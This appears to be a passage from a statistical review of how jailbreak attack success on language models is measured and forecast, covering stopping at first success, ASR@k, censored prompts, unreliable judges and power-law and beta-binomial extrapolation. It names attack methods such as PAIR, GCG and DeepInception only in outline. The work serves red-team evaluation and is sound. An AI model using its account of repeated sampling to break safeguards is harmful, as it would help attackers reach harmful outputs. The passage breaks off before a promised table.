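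Fletcher rejects the principle because it treats two experiments as equally good evidence even if one would support a false hypothesis much more often. The usual illustration is a sample of twelve fruit flies, nine with white eyes and three with red. A test of whether the two colours are equally common gives a p-value of 0.07 if the plan was to catch twelve flies, but 0.03 if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly. Fletcher concedes that committed supporters of the principle can accept this consequence.

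The disagreement has little practical effect for a single attack record, because the two upper confidence limits differ by a factor of 1.5, while each interval spans a factor of more than 100. It matters much more for a collection of records, because averaging their estimates combines repeated runs, and over repeated runs 1/N is biased whichever view of evidence one takes. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, also distinguish the ordinary sample average, which their review covers, from the unbiased estimate for inverse sampling.

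*The Bayesian Way* (2025) limits the principle to stopping rules that do not depend on the unknown parameters. A tester who chooses the number of attempts after unreported trials on the same prompt violates this condition, since those trials carry information about p. Barnard later accepted the principle for choosing among specified hypotheses, such as different constant values of p, but not for checking a single hypothesis without a specified alternative. Testing whether p is constant is often a check without a specified alternative.

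### Comparison with dead time

A tester who stops at the first success leaves the same kind of record as a detector whose dead time outlasts the run. Each record contains one event, its time or attempt number, and nothing afterwards. The likelihoods also correspond, with the number of attempts in place of live time. The comparison is therefore accurate about how much a single record can reveal, but misleading about what happened after the success.

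When a tester stops at the first success, the maximum likelihood estimate of the success rate is one divided by the number of attempts made. If the cap was 1,000 attempts and the tester stopped at 500, the estimate is 0.002. Dividing by the cap gives half that, 0.001, because it counts 500 attempts that never took place as failures. Dividing a particle detector's count by the full length of a run is a similar mistake, because it treats dead time as live time. A detector misses particles that arrive while it is dead, about ten if 10,000 arrive per second and it is dead for the last millisecond of the run. The count of successes needs no correction for such losses, because the tester made no attempts after stopping.

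Unlike a dead detector, a tester can continue after the first success. If p is constant, the wait from the first success to the second has the same distribution as the wait for the first. A tester who planned to stop but continues can therefore treat the further attempts as a separate study. The fraction of successes in, say, 5,000 new attempts is an unbiased estimate of p, even if the tester continued because the first success came surprisingly early. Applying Haldane's formula to both parts combined gives an unbiased estimate only if the tester set the number of successes in advance.

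A tester who continues after the first success must repeat the same procedure. If the attack searches for a prompt that works, resending the prompt it found measures how reliably that prompt works, not how hard it was to find. One method that Nguyen and colleagues tested revises its prompts over several rounds and can stop early when a judge model approves a response. They point out that stopping on a judge's decision can change which responses the target model generates.

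Further attempts on an unchanged prompt can also test whether p is constant. Suppose the first success comes at attempt 500 and the second within the next ten. If p is 0.002 throughout, the probability of a second success that soon is 2%. Even if p is 0.011, close to the upper confidence limit for 500 fixed attempts, it is only about 10%. The tester would then have reason to check whether something had changed between attempts, such as the model version, its settings or the conversation history.

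## A benchmark that stops each prompt at its first success

Benchmarks apply the procedure of the previous section to many prompts. Each run ends at the first success or at the cap. The usual result is ASR@k, the share of prompts broken within k attempts. Nguyen and colleagues define it in effect as

ASR@k = (prompts with a success in their first K_i attempts) / (all prompts)

where K_i is the number of attempts on prompt i. It is never more than k, and it is smaller than k if the run stopped early.

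### What early stopping preserves

Stopping at the first success does not affect ASR@k for any k up to the cap on attempts. If a prompt first breaks at attempt 7, it counts as unbroken in ASR@1 to ASR@6 and as broken from ASR@7 on, whatever further attempts would have produced. One set of runs with a cap of 100 therefore gives the same curve from ASR@1 to ASR@100 as making all 100 attempts on every prompt. The record contains no information about attempts beyond the cap.

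*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this property to compare ways of deciding which of 30 known attacks to try first. Each request gets at most five attacks, and the run stops at the first success. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trying the attacks in order of their past success rates succeeded on 36% of requests at the first attempt, 69% within three and 77% within five, all measured from the same runs. These percentages imply an average of between 2.5 and 2.9 attempts per request, compared with five without early stopping.

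### Prompts with different caps

Simple counting gives the wrong success rate if some prompts had a lower cap on attempts than others. Suppose a tester attacks 200 prompts, with a cap of 500 attempts on a randomly chosen half and 50 on the rest. Within 50 attempts, 40 prompts break, 20 in each half. Another 20 break between attempts 51 and 500, all in the half with the higher cap. The share of all prompts broken is 60/200, or 30%. This is too low for ASR@500 because 80 of the unbroken prompts got only 50 attempts. Leaving those 80 out gives 60/120, or 50%, which is too high because the 20 prompts that broke in the lower-cap half are still counted.

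The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, uses each prompt for as long as it was under attack. Let n_j be the number of prompts that received attempt j, and d_j the number that broke at that attempt. The estimated share still unbroken after k attempts is

S(k) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_k/n_k)

and ASR@k is 1 − S(k). Each ratio d_j/n_j estimates the hazard at attempt j, as in Coates's correction for photon counts, with prompts in place of laser pulses. In the example, 160 of 200 prompts survive the first 50 attempts, and 60 of the 80 still under attack survive the rest. The estimate of S(500) is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so ASR@500 is 40%.

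The Kaplan–Meier estimate works only if the cap on attempts is unrelated to a prompt's difficulty. If the tester had given up at attempt 50 on the 80 prompts that looked hopeless, and none of them would have broken by attempt 500, the correct figure would be 30% and the estimate would be too high.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. Each attempt is a conversation of up to ten turns that follows a different plan, or strategy. The benchmark has 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. Each prompt is tested with up to ten strategies, and testing stops at the first one in which the agent completes every step of the plan. If all ten fail, the prompt counts as censored.

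In English, ten strategies broke 85.2% of prompts for Qwen3-Next, 59.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 44.3% for GPT-5.1. Because every prompt had the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the simple share of broken prompts. Each n_j is the previous one minus the prompts that have just broken, so the product reduces to the final number of survivors divided by the initial number of prompts. The estimate would differ from the simple share only if some runs had ended early for reasons other than a success.

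Talokar and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with Greenwood's formula, which treats the 176 prompts as independent. For GPT-5.1 at ten strategies, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. But the prompts are 44 tasks in four wordings each, and attacks on the four wordings of a task are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only 44 independent results and the margin would be about 15 points.

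To summarise how early the successes come, the researchers add up ASR@1 to ASR@10 and call the sum the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. An agent that reaches 60% within ten strategies would score 6.0 if every success came at the first strategy and 0.6 if every success came at the tenth. The average number of strategies used per prompt is 10 plus ASR@10 minus this sum.

Comparing hazards between languages shows no consistent advantage to attacking in a language other than English. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. Counting a prompt as broken if it broke in any of seven languages raised the share of prompts broken for GPT-5.1 from 44.3% to 77.3%. Part of this increase probably comes from the extra attempts, since the combined figure allows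 up to 70 conversations per prompt instead of ten.

### From broken prompts to a rate per attempt

Records that give ASR@k exactly can give a very misleading success rate per attempt. Suppose half of the prompts in a large benchmark have p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.001, so the average p is 0.25. The tester could divide all successes by all attempts, which is called pooling. Alternatively, the tester could calculate 1/N for each prompt, count unbroken prompts as zero, and take the average. The expected results depend on the cap:

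| Cap | Prompts broken | All successes / all attempts | Average of 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.084 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 55% | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.0026 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.0020 | 0.35 |

With a cap of 1,000, the pooled estimate is about a hundredth of the true average. The expected number of successes on a prompt is p times the expected number of attempts, so pooling averages p across prompts, weighting each prompt by its expected number of attempts. Easy prompts receive two attempts on average and hard ones receive 632, so the hard prompts have 99.7% of the weight.

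As the cap grows, every prompt eventually contributes exactly one success, after 1/p attempts on average. The pooled estimate approaches the number of prompts divided by the sum of their values of 1/p, which is the harmonic mean of p. For these two kinds of prompt it is 2/(2 + 1,000), or 0.0020. The harmonic mean is useful for planning because its reciprocal, 501, is the average number of attempts per prompt needed to break them all, but it is not the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen prompt succeeds.

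The average of 1/N is too high because 1/N is biased upward on each prompt. Here the easy prompts dominate the average, and their estimates average 0.69 instead of 0.5. If the benchmark had only the hard prompts, the average of 1/N with a cap of 1,000 would be 6.7 times the true p.

ASR@1, the share of prompts whose first attempt succeeds, is an unbiased estimate of the average p. It averages the unbiased single-prompt estimate from the previous section, and this average is quite informative over a whole benchmark even though the estimate is useless for one prompt. With 50 prompts of each kind, its standard error is 3.5 percentage points. However, ASR@1 uses only the first attempt on each prompt, so it needs many prompts when successes are rare. Nine out of ten benchmarks of 100 prompts, all with p = 0.001, would have no success at the first attempt. In that case, the tester could continue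 each run to a second success and average Haldane's estimate over the prompts.

As the first section showed, even the correct average p does not determine ASR@k. Here, calculating ASR@10 from the average of 0.25 gives 94%, and from the pooled rate of 0.0026 gives 2.5%, but the true figure is 50%.

### Average queries per success

Many papers report how many attempts, or queries to the target model, an attack needed on the prompts it broke. In *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024), for example, the cap was 150 queries and the averages cover successful runs only. This is truncation. As with a radiation counter that drops its empty runs, the average approaches half the cap when success within the cap is unlikely, however hard the prompts are. If all prompts have the same p, a cap of 150 gives:

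| True p | Prompts broken | Average queries, successful runs only | All queries / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 78% | 57 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 14% | 74 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5% | 75 | 10,000 |

Between the second and last rows, the attack becomes 100 times less effective, but the average for successful runs rises by only about a third.

This average can also make a better attack look worse. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 prompts after ten queries each. Another breaks the same 50 just as quickly, and 20 more after 100 queries each. The second attack averages about 36 queries per success, compared with ten for the first, although it is at least as good on every prompt.

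*AutoDAN-Turbo* reports using 87% fewer queries than two earlier methods, and notes that including failed runs would raise the earlier methods' counts because they reached the query limit more often. Truncation therefore probably made the advantage look smaller than it was. However, the count excludes the queries used beforehand to build the attack's library of strategies.

Counting each failed run at the full cap avoids the truncation. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does this in its "average total attempts", so a run that fails after five attempts adds five to the total. This average accurately measures how many attempts are made under that cap, but it can't exceed the cap, so it hardly distinguishes between very hard prompts.

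*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) combines success and the number of steps used into one score. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.2. The penalty grows with the square of the share of allowed extra steps that the run used. For GCG, an attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request, the score was 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points below the ordinary success rate. For PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt, the scores on three models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, against success rates of 17%, 31% and 60%. Each score is exactly 80% of the success rate, so every successful run received the maximum penalty. Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments. Its scores therefore contain no information about how early the successes came.

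### Why the hazard falls

In most benchmarks, the remaining prompts become harder to break as the attempts go on. The GPT-5.2 figures above imply that 36% of requests broke at the first attempt, about 30% of the remaining ones at each of the next two, and about 14% at each of the last two. Two obvious reasons here are that the easiest requests leave first and that the tester starts with the attacks that have the best records.

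Even if the tester repeats the same attack, the hazard can fall for more than one reason. In the benchmark with p = 0.5 and p = 0.001, it falls from 25% at the first attempt to 0.2% at the tenth and 0.1% at the twentieth, although no prompt's p changes. The hazard could also fall by the same steps if all prompts were identical but each failure made the next attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps because the model sees its earlier refusals in the conversation. The first successes would then have exactly the same distribution, so a tester who records only one first success per prompt cannot distinguish the two explanations, however many prompts are tested.

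A rising hazard would be more informative, because a mixture of prompts with constant success probabilities can only have a constant or falling hazard. A clear rise would therefore mean that the attempts changed, as when an attack adapts to earlier failures.

To explain a falling hazard, the tester has to keep sampling after the first success. One option is a second run, started from scratch, on every prompt. If prompts differ in difficulty as in the example, those that broke at the first attempt in the first run will do so again about 50% of the time. If all prompts are identical and only the position in the run matters, they will do so 25% of the time. The tester can also continue the original run past its first success to see whether successes cluster within a run.

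Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, sampled well past the first success. He tested 400 harmful prompts on two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and added random noise to the prompts. One data set has 10,000 noisy versions of each prompt, with one response per version. The other has 100 versions of each prompt, with 300 responses per version. Prompt difficulty was strongly correlated between the two data sets, at 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one, so difficulty under this attack is mostly a stable property of the prompt.

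When every attempt uses fresh noise, attempts on the same prompt are independent by design, so a falling hazard across the benchmark must come from differences between prompts. Biroli calculates each prompt's curve from its total number of successes, without using their order, so the curves can't serve as a separate test of independence.

In the data set with 300 responses per version, the hazard also falls within single prompts, because some noisy versions of a prompt are much more effective than others. If the first 50 responses to one version all fail, that version is probably one of the less effective ones, and the next response is less likely to succeed than the first was. Whether attempts on a prompt are independent therefore depends on whether the tester draws new noise each time.

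Biroli keeps unbroken prompts in the analysis as censored observations. For one Llama model, leaving out the prompts with too few successes to analyse individually would have roughly doubled the estimated typical success probability.

### First hits that are false alarms

A tester who stops at the first flagged response may stop at a false alarm. Suppose p is 0.0001 and the judge flags every real success, but also 0.1% of harmless responses. A million attempts would produce about 100 real successes and 1,000 false alarms. The first flagged response in a run is therefore real only about 9% of the time, whether it comes at attempt 5 or 5,000.

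With a cap of 1,000 attempts, the judge would mark 67% of prompts as broken, although only 9.5% would produce a real success in that many attempts. Checking the hits by hand would confirm real successes on only 6.1% of prompts, which is too low because most runs stopped at a false alarm before a real success could occur. To correct this, the tester can resume the attack whenever a hit turns out to be false. If that is no longer possible, the run should count as censored at the rejected hit, with no success up to that attempt. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for a large benchmark would then be near 9.5%, provided that false alarms are no more common on easy prompts than on hard ones.

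Early stopping therefore leaves ASR@k unchanged only if success is scored by the same judge that decided when to stop. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast automated scorer stops the attack, and five language models from different developers then check every candidate success. A success is confirmed only if at least four of the five agree that the response is harmful. This removes many false hits, but unless the attack resumes after a rejection, the confirmed share will be too low. Over 6,840 attempts, four of the judges each rated between 58% and 67% of responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% harmful. For the 80% that Gemini did not flag, all four of the other judges had to agree to confirm a success.

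Real false alarm rates can be far above 0.1%. The judging system in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. If these false alarms were independent, a model that never gave a hazardous response would appear to give one on 91% of prompts within five attempts. The benchmark's developers warn against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise, and grade systems relative to a fixed reference instead.

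For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%), even though they counted partial compliance with a request as harmful. The study recommends collecting several hits per prompt instead of stopping at the first. If each hit had an independent 22% chance of being real, five hits would include at least one real success 70% of the time, and ten would do so 91% of the time. But hits on the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that never works produces only false hits, however many the tester collects.

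Missed successes cause the opposite error, because the run continues and the first recorded success comes too late or not at all. Biroli had 500 responses from the smaller model checked by hand. Of the responses flagged by the more lenient judge, 14% were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. But 3% of the responses that both judges passed were also harmful, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 9%. The lenient judge flagged 4.4% of all responses, so 10,000 responses would contain about 60 real successes among those it flagged and nearly 300 among those both judges passed. Even at 1%, the missed successes would outnumber the real successes it flagged.

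Asking the same judge again removes only its random errors. In tests on ten prompts, *The Great Pretender* found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when ten verdicts in a row had to be "harmful" instead of one. PAIR's rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. A judge at temperature zero can still make the same mistake every time.

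### One benchmark, three judges and two budgets

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the judge and the number of attempts can change a benchmark's results. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. Averaged over attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier, and 26.8% with a language model given detailed scoring instructions.

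The largest disagreement concerned an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first under the phrase check, at 96.0%, and last under the language model, at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 responses selected from one target model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, so the phrase check counts them as successes. The judges also differ in more than strictness. An attack called DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional scenario, had no successes in 150 cases under the classifier but 56 under the language model.

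In the 100-response experiment mentioned in the first section, the researchers sent the same 50 requests to Llama 2 7B with no attack applied and no early stopping:

| Judge | Requests with a success, one response each | Requests with a success, 100 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 0% | 50% |

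An informal manual review put the figure for 100 responses at about 42%. Because no run stopped early, the stricter judges could evaluate later responses. If each run had stopped at the first response without a refusal phrase, they would have had only one response per request to evaluate.

The 100% result is saturated, so it sets only a lower limit on p, the probability that a response succeeds. If p were the same for every request and below 0.028, all 50 requests would break within 100 responses less than 5% of the time. The single responses set an upper limit, because with no successes in 50, p is unlikely to be above 0.058.

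With the language-model judge, 50% of requests were broken within 100 responses. If all requests were alike, this would correspond to a success probability of p = 0.007 per response. At that rate, a test of one response per request would find no successes about 70% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of safety under repeated sampling. However, the requests are unlikely to be alike, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that their result for 100 responses does not itself measure a probability per response.

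Changing the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. With one response per request, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests, according to the language-model judge. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, using five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five responses per request and the rewriting method only one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting method's fell to 16%.

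If every request had p = 0.32 under DeepInception, five responses would have broken 85% of them, but they broke 66%. The gap could mean that requests differ in difficulty, but the evidence is weak. With 50 requests, the initial 32% is also compatible with every request having p = 0.2, which would give 67% after five responses.

The reversal does not show which attack is better. For rewriting, the change cut both the number of responses and the number of starting points, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even when the attacks have equal response limits, rewriting makes extra calls to the model to revise and check its prompts. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment or validate the language-model judge independently, and some of the eight attacks used that same model to guide their search. They recommend reporting success rates at several budgets. For an attack that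 just repeats its attempts, the recorded times of first success are enough to calculate the rate at every budget up to the cap.

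## Forecasts of attack success beyond the tested number of attempts

The attempt numbers of the first successes give ASR@k for every k up to the cap. Testers often want to estimate ASR@k beyond the cap, because an attacker with an automated script can make far more attempts than an evaluation budget allows. Those values depend on the prompts that are still unbroken, and the data show only that their success probabilities are low. Every forecast therefore requires an assumption about how the success probability p varies across prompts, especially near zero.

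### Why the average follows a power law

In 2024, two research groups independently noticed the same regularity. One had let models try maths problems thousands of times, and the other had done the same with jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety training. In both cases, the success rate across the whole benchmark roughly followed

−ln(ASR@k) ≈ A × k^(−b)

where A and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When ASR@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of unbroken prompts. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides that share by 10^b.

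Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is surprising, because the chance that k attempts on a single prompt all fail falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this chance is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. A power law with exponent b = 0.5 would only lower it from 37% to 12% over the same range.

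Their explanation is that p differs greatly between prompts. After k attempts per prompt, attacks have succeeded on nearly all prompts with p well above 1/k and on almost none with p well below it. The share of prompts with no success is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If many prompts have very small values of p, this share shrinks slowly as k grows, even though the probability that all k attempts fail on any given prompt falls exponentially.

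Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. Suppose that near zero the density of p across prompts is approximately C × p^(b−1). For large k, the unbroken share is then approximately

C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b implies a density of this shape. One of the conditions is that no share of the prompts has p exactly equal to zero. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the density near zero is constant, so b is 1, and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(k + 1). If p never falls below some positive minimum, there is no power law, and the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially.

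Strictly speaking, this second case applies to any benchmark in which every prompt can break, because one prompt must have the lowest p. The power law is therefore only an approximation, which holds until there are enough attempts to break even the hardest prompts.

The jailbreak data cover 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For text attacks, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.26 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. If the fitted curves continued to hold, ASR@k would reach 95% after about 5,800 attempts for GPT-4o mini and about 145 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The data end at 10,000 attempts, so the Gemini forecast extends more than 10,000 times beyond them. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded on every prompt within the cap, and the success rate rose faster than any power law, as one would expect if no prompts had p near zero.

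Researchers usually estimate b by fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the prompts' individual success rates and calculate b from it. A prompt with no success in n samples has an unknown p that is probably below about 1/n, so they make the distribution's probability below 1/n match the share of such prompts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error to about a tenth of the straight-line method's, or equivalently needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same error. On real data, they compared the two methods only with all available samples, and the results broadly agreed. This comparison does not show which method forecasts better from a small sample.

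### How the jailbreak data were collected

Schaeffer and colleagues refer to "independent attempts" throughout, but explain in an appendix that this is not fully correct for the jailbreaks. The maths data contain 10,000 attempts on every problem. For each jailbreak prompt, sampling ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

Early stopping does not change ASR@k up to the cap, so it does not affect the power law in the benchmark average, but it does affect estimates of individual success rates. For a prompt with p = 0.0001, successes divided by attempts would average about five times the true rate if the record includes the whole final batch, compared with 9.2 times for 1/N.

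The researchers think the problem requires only a minor correction to their argument. They suspect that it explains why their two estimates of b agree less well for jailbreaks than for maths. They also report that individual jailbreak prompts follow the exponential curve but, as the previous section explained, runs that stop at the first success can't test this. Good evidence for exponential decline on individual prompts has to come from the maths problems, where sampling continued after the first success.

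### A beta distribution of success probabilities

Forecasting from first-success data requires choosing a family of distributions for p, usually the beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so by the theorem above, α is the exponent of the power law.

If p follows this distribution, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt first breaks at attempt n is

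P(N = n) = B(α + 1, β + n − 1) / B(α, β)

and the chance that it survives c attempts is

P(N > c) = B(α, β + c) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The likelihood for a benchmark is the product of one such factor per prompt, using P(N = n) for a prompt that broke at attempt n and P(N > c) for one that reached the cap. Statisticians call this the beta-geometric model. Schaeffer and colleagues derive a more general formula, which allows for any planned number of successes and for a maximum value of p below 1, and recommend it with a correction for the cap.

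If α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, p averages 0.01. Half of the prompts break within about 148 attempts, but about 8% have p below 0.0001.

| Attempts k | Unbroken, Beta(0.5, 49.5) | Unbroken if all p = 0.01 | Average attempts per prompt with cap k, Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 57% | 37% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 0.004% | 357 |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | Practically none | 1,309 |
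| 100,000 | 2.2% | Practically none | 4,342 |

After ten attempts, the two benchmarks have similar shares of unbroken prompts. After 1,000 attempts, more than a fifth of the prompts in the mixed benchmark are still unbroken, compared with about one in 23,000 in the benchmark where every prompt has the same chance of success per attempt, p = 0.01.

The averages in the last column keep growing as the cap rises, without approaching a limit. A prompt with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the average of 1/p over a beta distribution is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, it is infinite. Unlike the infinite expectation of 1/T for a single radiation count, this infinite average is a property of the prompts, so a better estimator cannot remove it. Each prompt takes a finite number of attempts on average, but so many prompts are extremely hard that the mean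 of these averages is infinite. In a real benchmark, the average number of attempts needed to break every prompt would be finite but would depend almost entirely on the hardest few.

The model also gives the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt on a prompt succeeds after n failures. It equals α/(α + β + n). In the example, it falls from 1 in 100 at the start to 1 in 300 after 100 failures and 1 in 2,100 after 1,000.

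A fitted beta distribution can also forecast results for individual prompts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) takes this approach with 57 maths problems. It fits one distribution to all of them, then updates it with each problem's own record, so that u successes in m attempts turn Beta(α, β) into Beta(α + u, β + m − u). In the example, a prompt that broke at attempt 5 would have an expected p of 1.5/55, or 0.027, compared with 0.2 from 1/N. A prompt that has survived 1,000 attempts would have a 28% chance of breaking within the next 1,000. These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed distribution because one prompt's record contains so little information.

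### Fitting the curve or the counts

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise both ways of estimating the power law. (Pass@k is ASR@k applied to tasks in general.) Fitting a line to the curve treats its points as independent measurements with equal errors, although they all come from the same attempts. For a single prompt with at least one success and one failure, the estimate at any k fixes the estimates at all other k. The errors are also very unequal. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and 100 samples, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. A power law also holds only for large k, so a line fitted to a small sample may describe the wrong part of the curve, and some benchmarks may not follow a power law at all.

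They also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution. In their tests, they found that sorting the observed success rates into bins before fitting put too much weight on very small values of p. The method also estimates the largest possible p with a formula that resembles one for the uniform distribution and has no clear justification for a beta distribution.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the counts directly. If a prompt has s successes in b attempts, its contribution to the likelihood is

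(b choose s) × B(α + s, β + b − s) / B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial model. The number of attempts b can differ between prompts, and a prompt without any success needs no special treatment.

With one success in N attempts, the beta-binomial probability equals N times the beta-geometric probability. The factor N does not depend on α or β, so the same values of α and β maximize both likelihoods. A tester can therefore enter first-success data into a beta-binomial program without changing the estimates, as long as b is the number of attempts actually made, not the cap.

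They tested the method on maths problems, programming problems and jailbreaks, forecasting pass@k for k up to 1,000 from roughly one to 100 attempts per problem. They compared these forecasts with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their method's forecasts were the closest across models and data sets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. The method with bins consistently underestimated success at large k, while the fitted lines often gave success rates above 100%.

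Two details limit what these comparisons show. First, as written in the paper, the regression fits a power law to the success rate. The law that Schaeffer and colleagues describe applies to the negative logarithm of that rate and never predicts a rate above 100%, so the regression's forecasts above 100% are not evidence against it. Second, Kazdan and colleagues describe the jailbreak data as success counts out of 10,000 trials per prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of sampling that stopped at the first success. The results for maths and programming do not have this second problem.

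### Spending attempts on the hardest prompts

An equal number of attempts on every prompt wastes many of them. Once a tester knows that a prompt breaks about half the time, further attempts on it say almost nothing about ASR@1000. Kazdan and colleagues calculate the best allocation for a simple estimator that uses each prompt's observed success rate. The number of attempts on a prompt should be proportional to

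√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1))

A prompt should get the most attempts when its success rate per attempt, p, is 1/(2k), where k is the number of attempts the forecast covers. For k = 1,000, a prompt with p = 0.0005 should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.01. It should get about four times as many as one with p = 0.00001, for which an attack is unlikely to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

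The tester does not know p in advance, so the proposed rule chooses each prompt using the results so far. At each step, the tester tries the prompt with the fewest successes, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. No prompt has a success at the start, so the tester cycles through all of them. Once a prompt succeeds, the tester sets it aside until every other prompt has also succeeded once.

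As long as any prompt remains unbroken, this rule produces the same record as a benchmark that stops each prompt at its first success. Every broken prompt has exactly one success, and the numbers of attempts on the unbroken prompts differ by at most one. Stopping at the first success is therefore a sensible way to use a limited number of attempts when forecasting ASR@k at large k, even though it estimates p poorly for any one prompt.

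In simulations, the rule helped most when a few very hard prompts were mixed with many easy ones. It made little difference when most prompts were hard, because almost no prompts dropped out early and the attempts were spread nearly evenly. In one test with 64 problems, uniformly distributed p and 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with the rule, both using the beta-binomial fit. With the older fit, the errors were 17 and 5 points. This was an easy test for the beta-binomial method, since the uniform distribution is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. On the real data, the researchers could not separate the benefit of the rule from that of the better fit.

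The likelihood remains valid when testers choose attempts based on earlier results, provided that each attempt is a fresh draw with a fixed p for its prompt and that the choice of the next prompt depends only on past outcomes. The selection rule then multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve α or β. This extends the stopping-rule argument from the section on single prompts to the choice of prompt. The first condition excludes attacks that learn from earlier refusals.

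Kazdan and colleagues also prove that, if every p is above zero and below 1, the fit converges as the number of attempts grows. But it converges to the beta distribution that best matches the prompts' true success probabilities, and they warn that this distribution may still give the wrong forecast. The benchmark from the previous section, with half of the prompts at p = 0.5 and half at p = 0.001, shows how wrong it can be. With unlimited sampling of every prompt, the fit would approach Beta(0.27, 1.05):

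| Attempts | True success rate | Forecast from the best beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 55% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 92% |

A beta distribution can't represent two separate groups of prompts. It places some probability in the gap between them, on prompts of medium difficulty, which makes the forecast too high at 100 attempts. It also places some on prompts harder than any in the benchmark, which makes the forecast too low at 10,000.

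### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test on jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They too describe the earlier jailbreak data as first-success records, but their own runs continue after a success. They tested all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges, sampling each of the 159 HarmBench prompts 10,000 times per combination. They then drew 100 results per prompt at random, fitted a beta-binomial model to them, and compared its forecast of ASR@1000 with the rate in the full data. They repeated this five times.

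Their preferred forecast starts from the observed success rate at n attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend it to N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken prompts by 10^(−α). A small α therefore means that attacks break the remaining prompts slowly, although Feng and colleagues at one point say it means that risk grows rapidly.

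For comparison, they used a naive forecast that takes each prompt's observed success rate as its true p. A prompt with no success in 100 attempts then has p = 0 and never breaks, so the forecast is usually too low. These are four of the 12 combinations, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the target:

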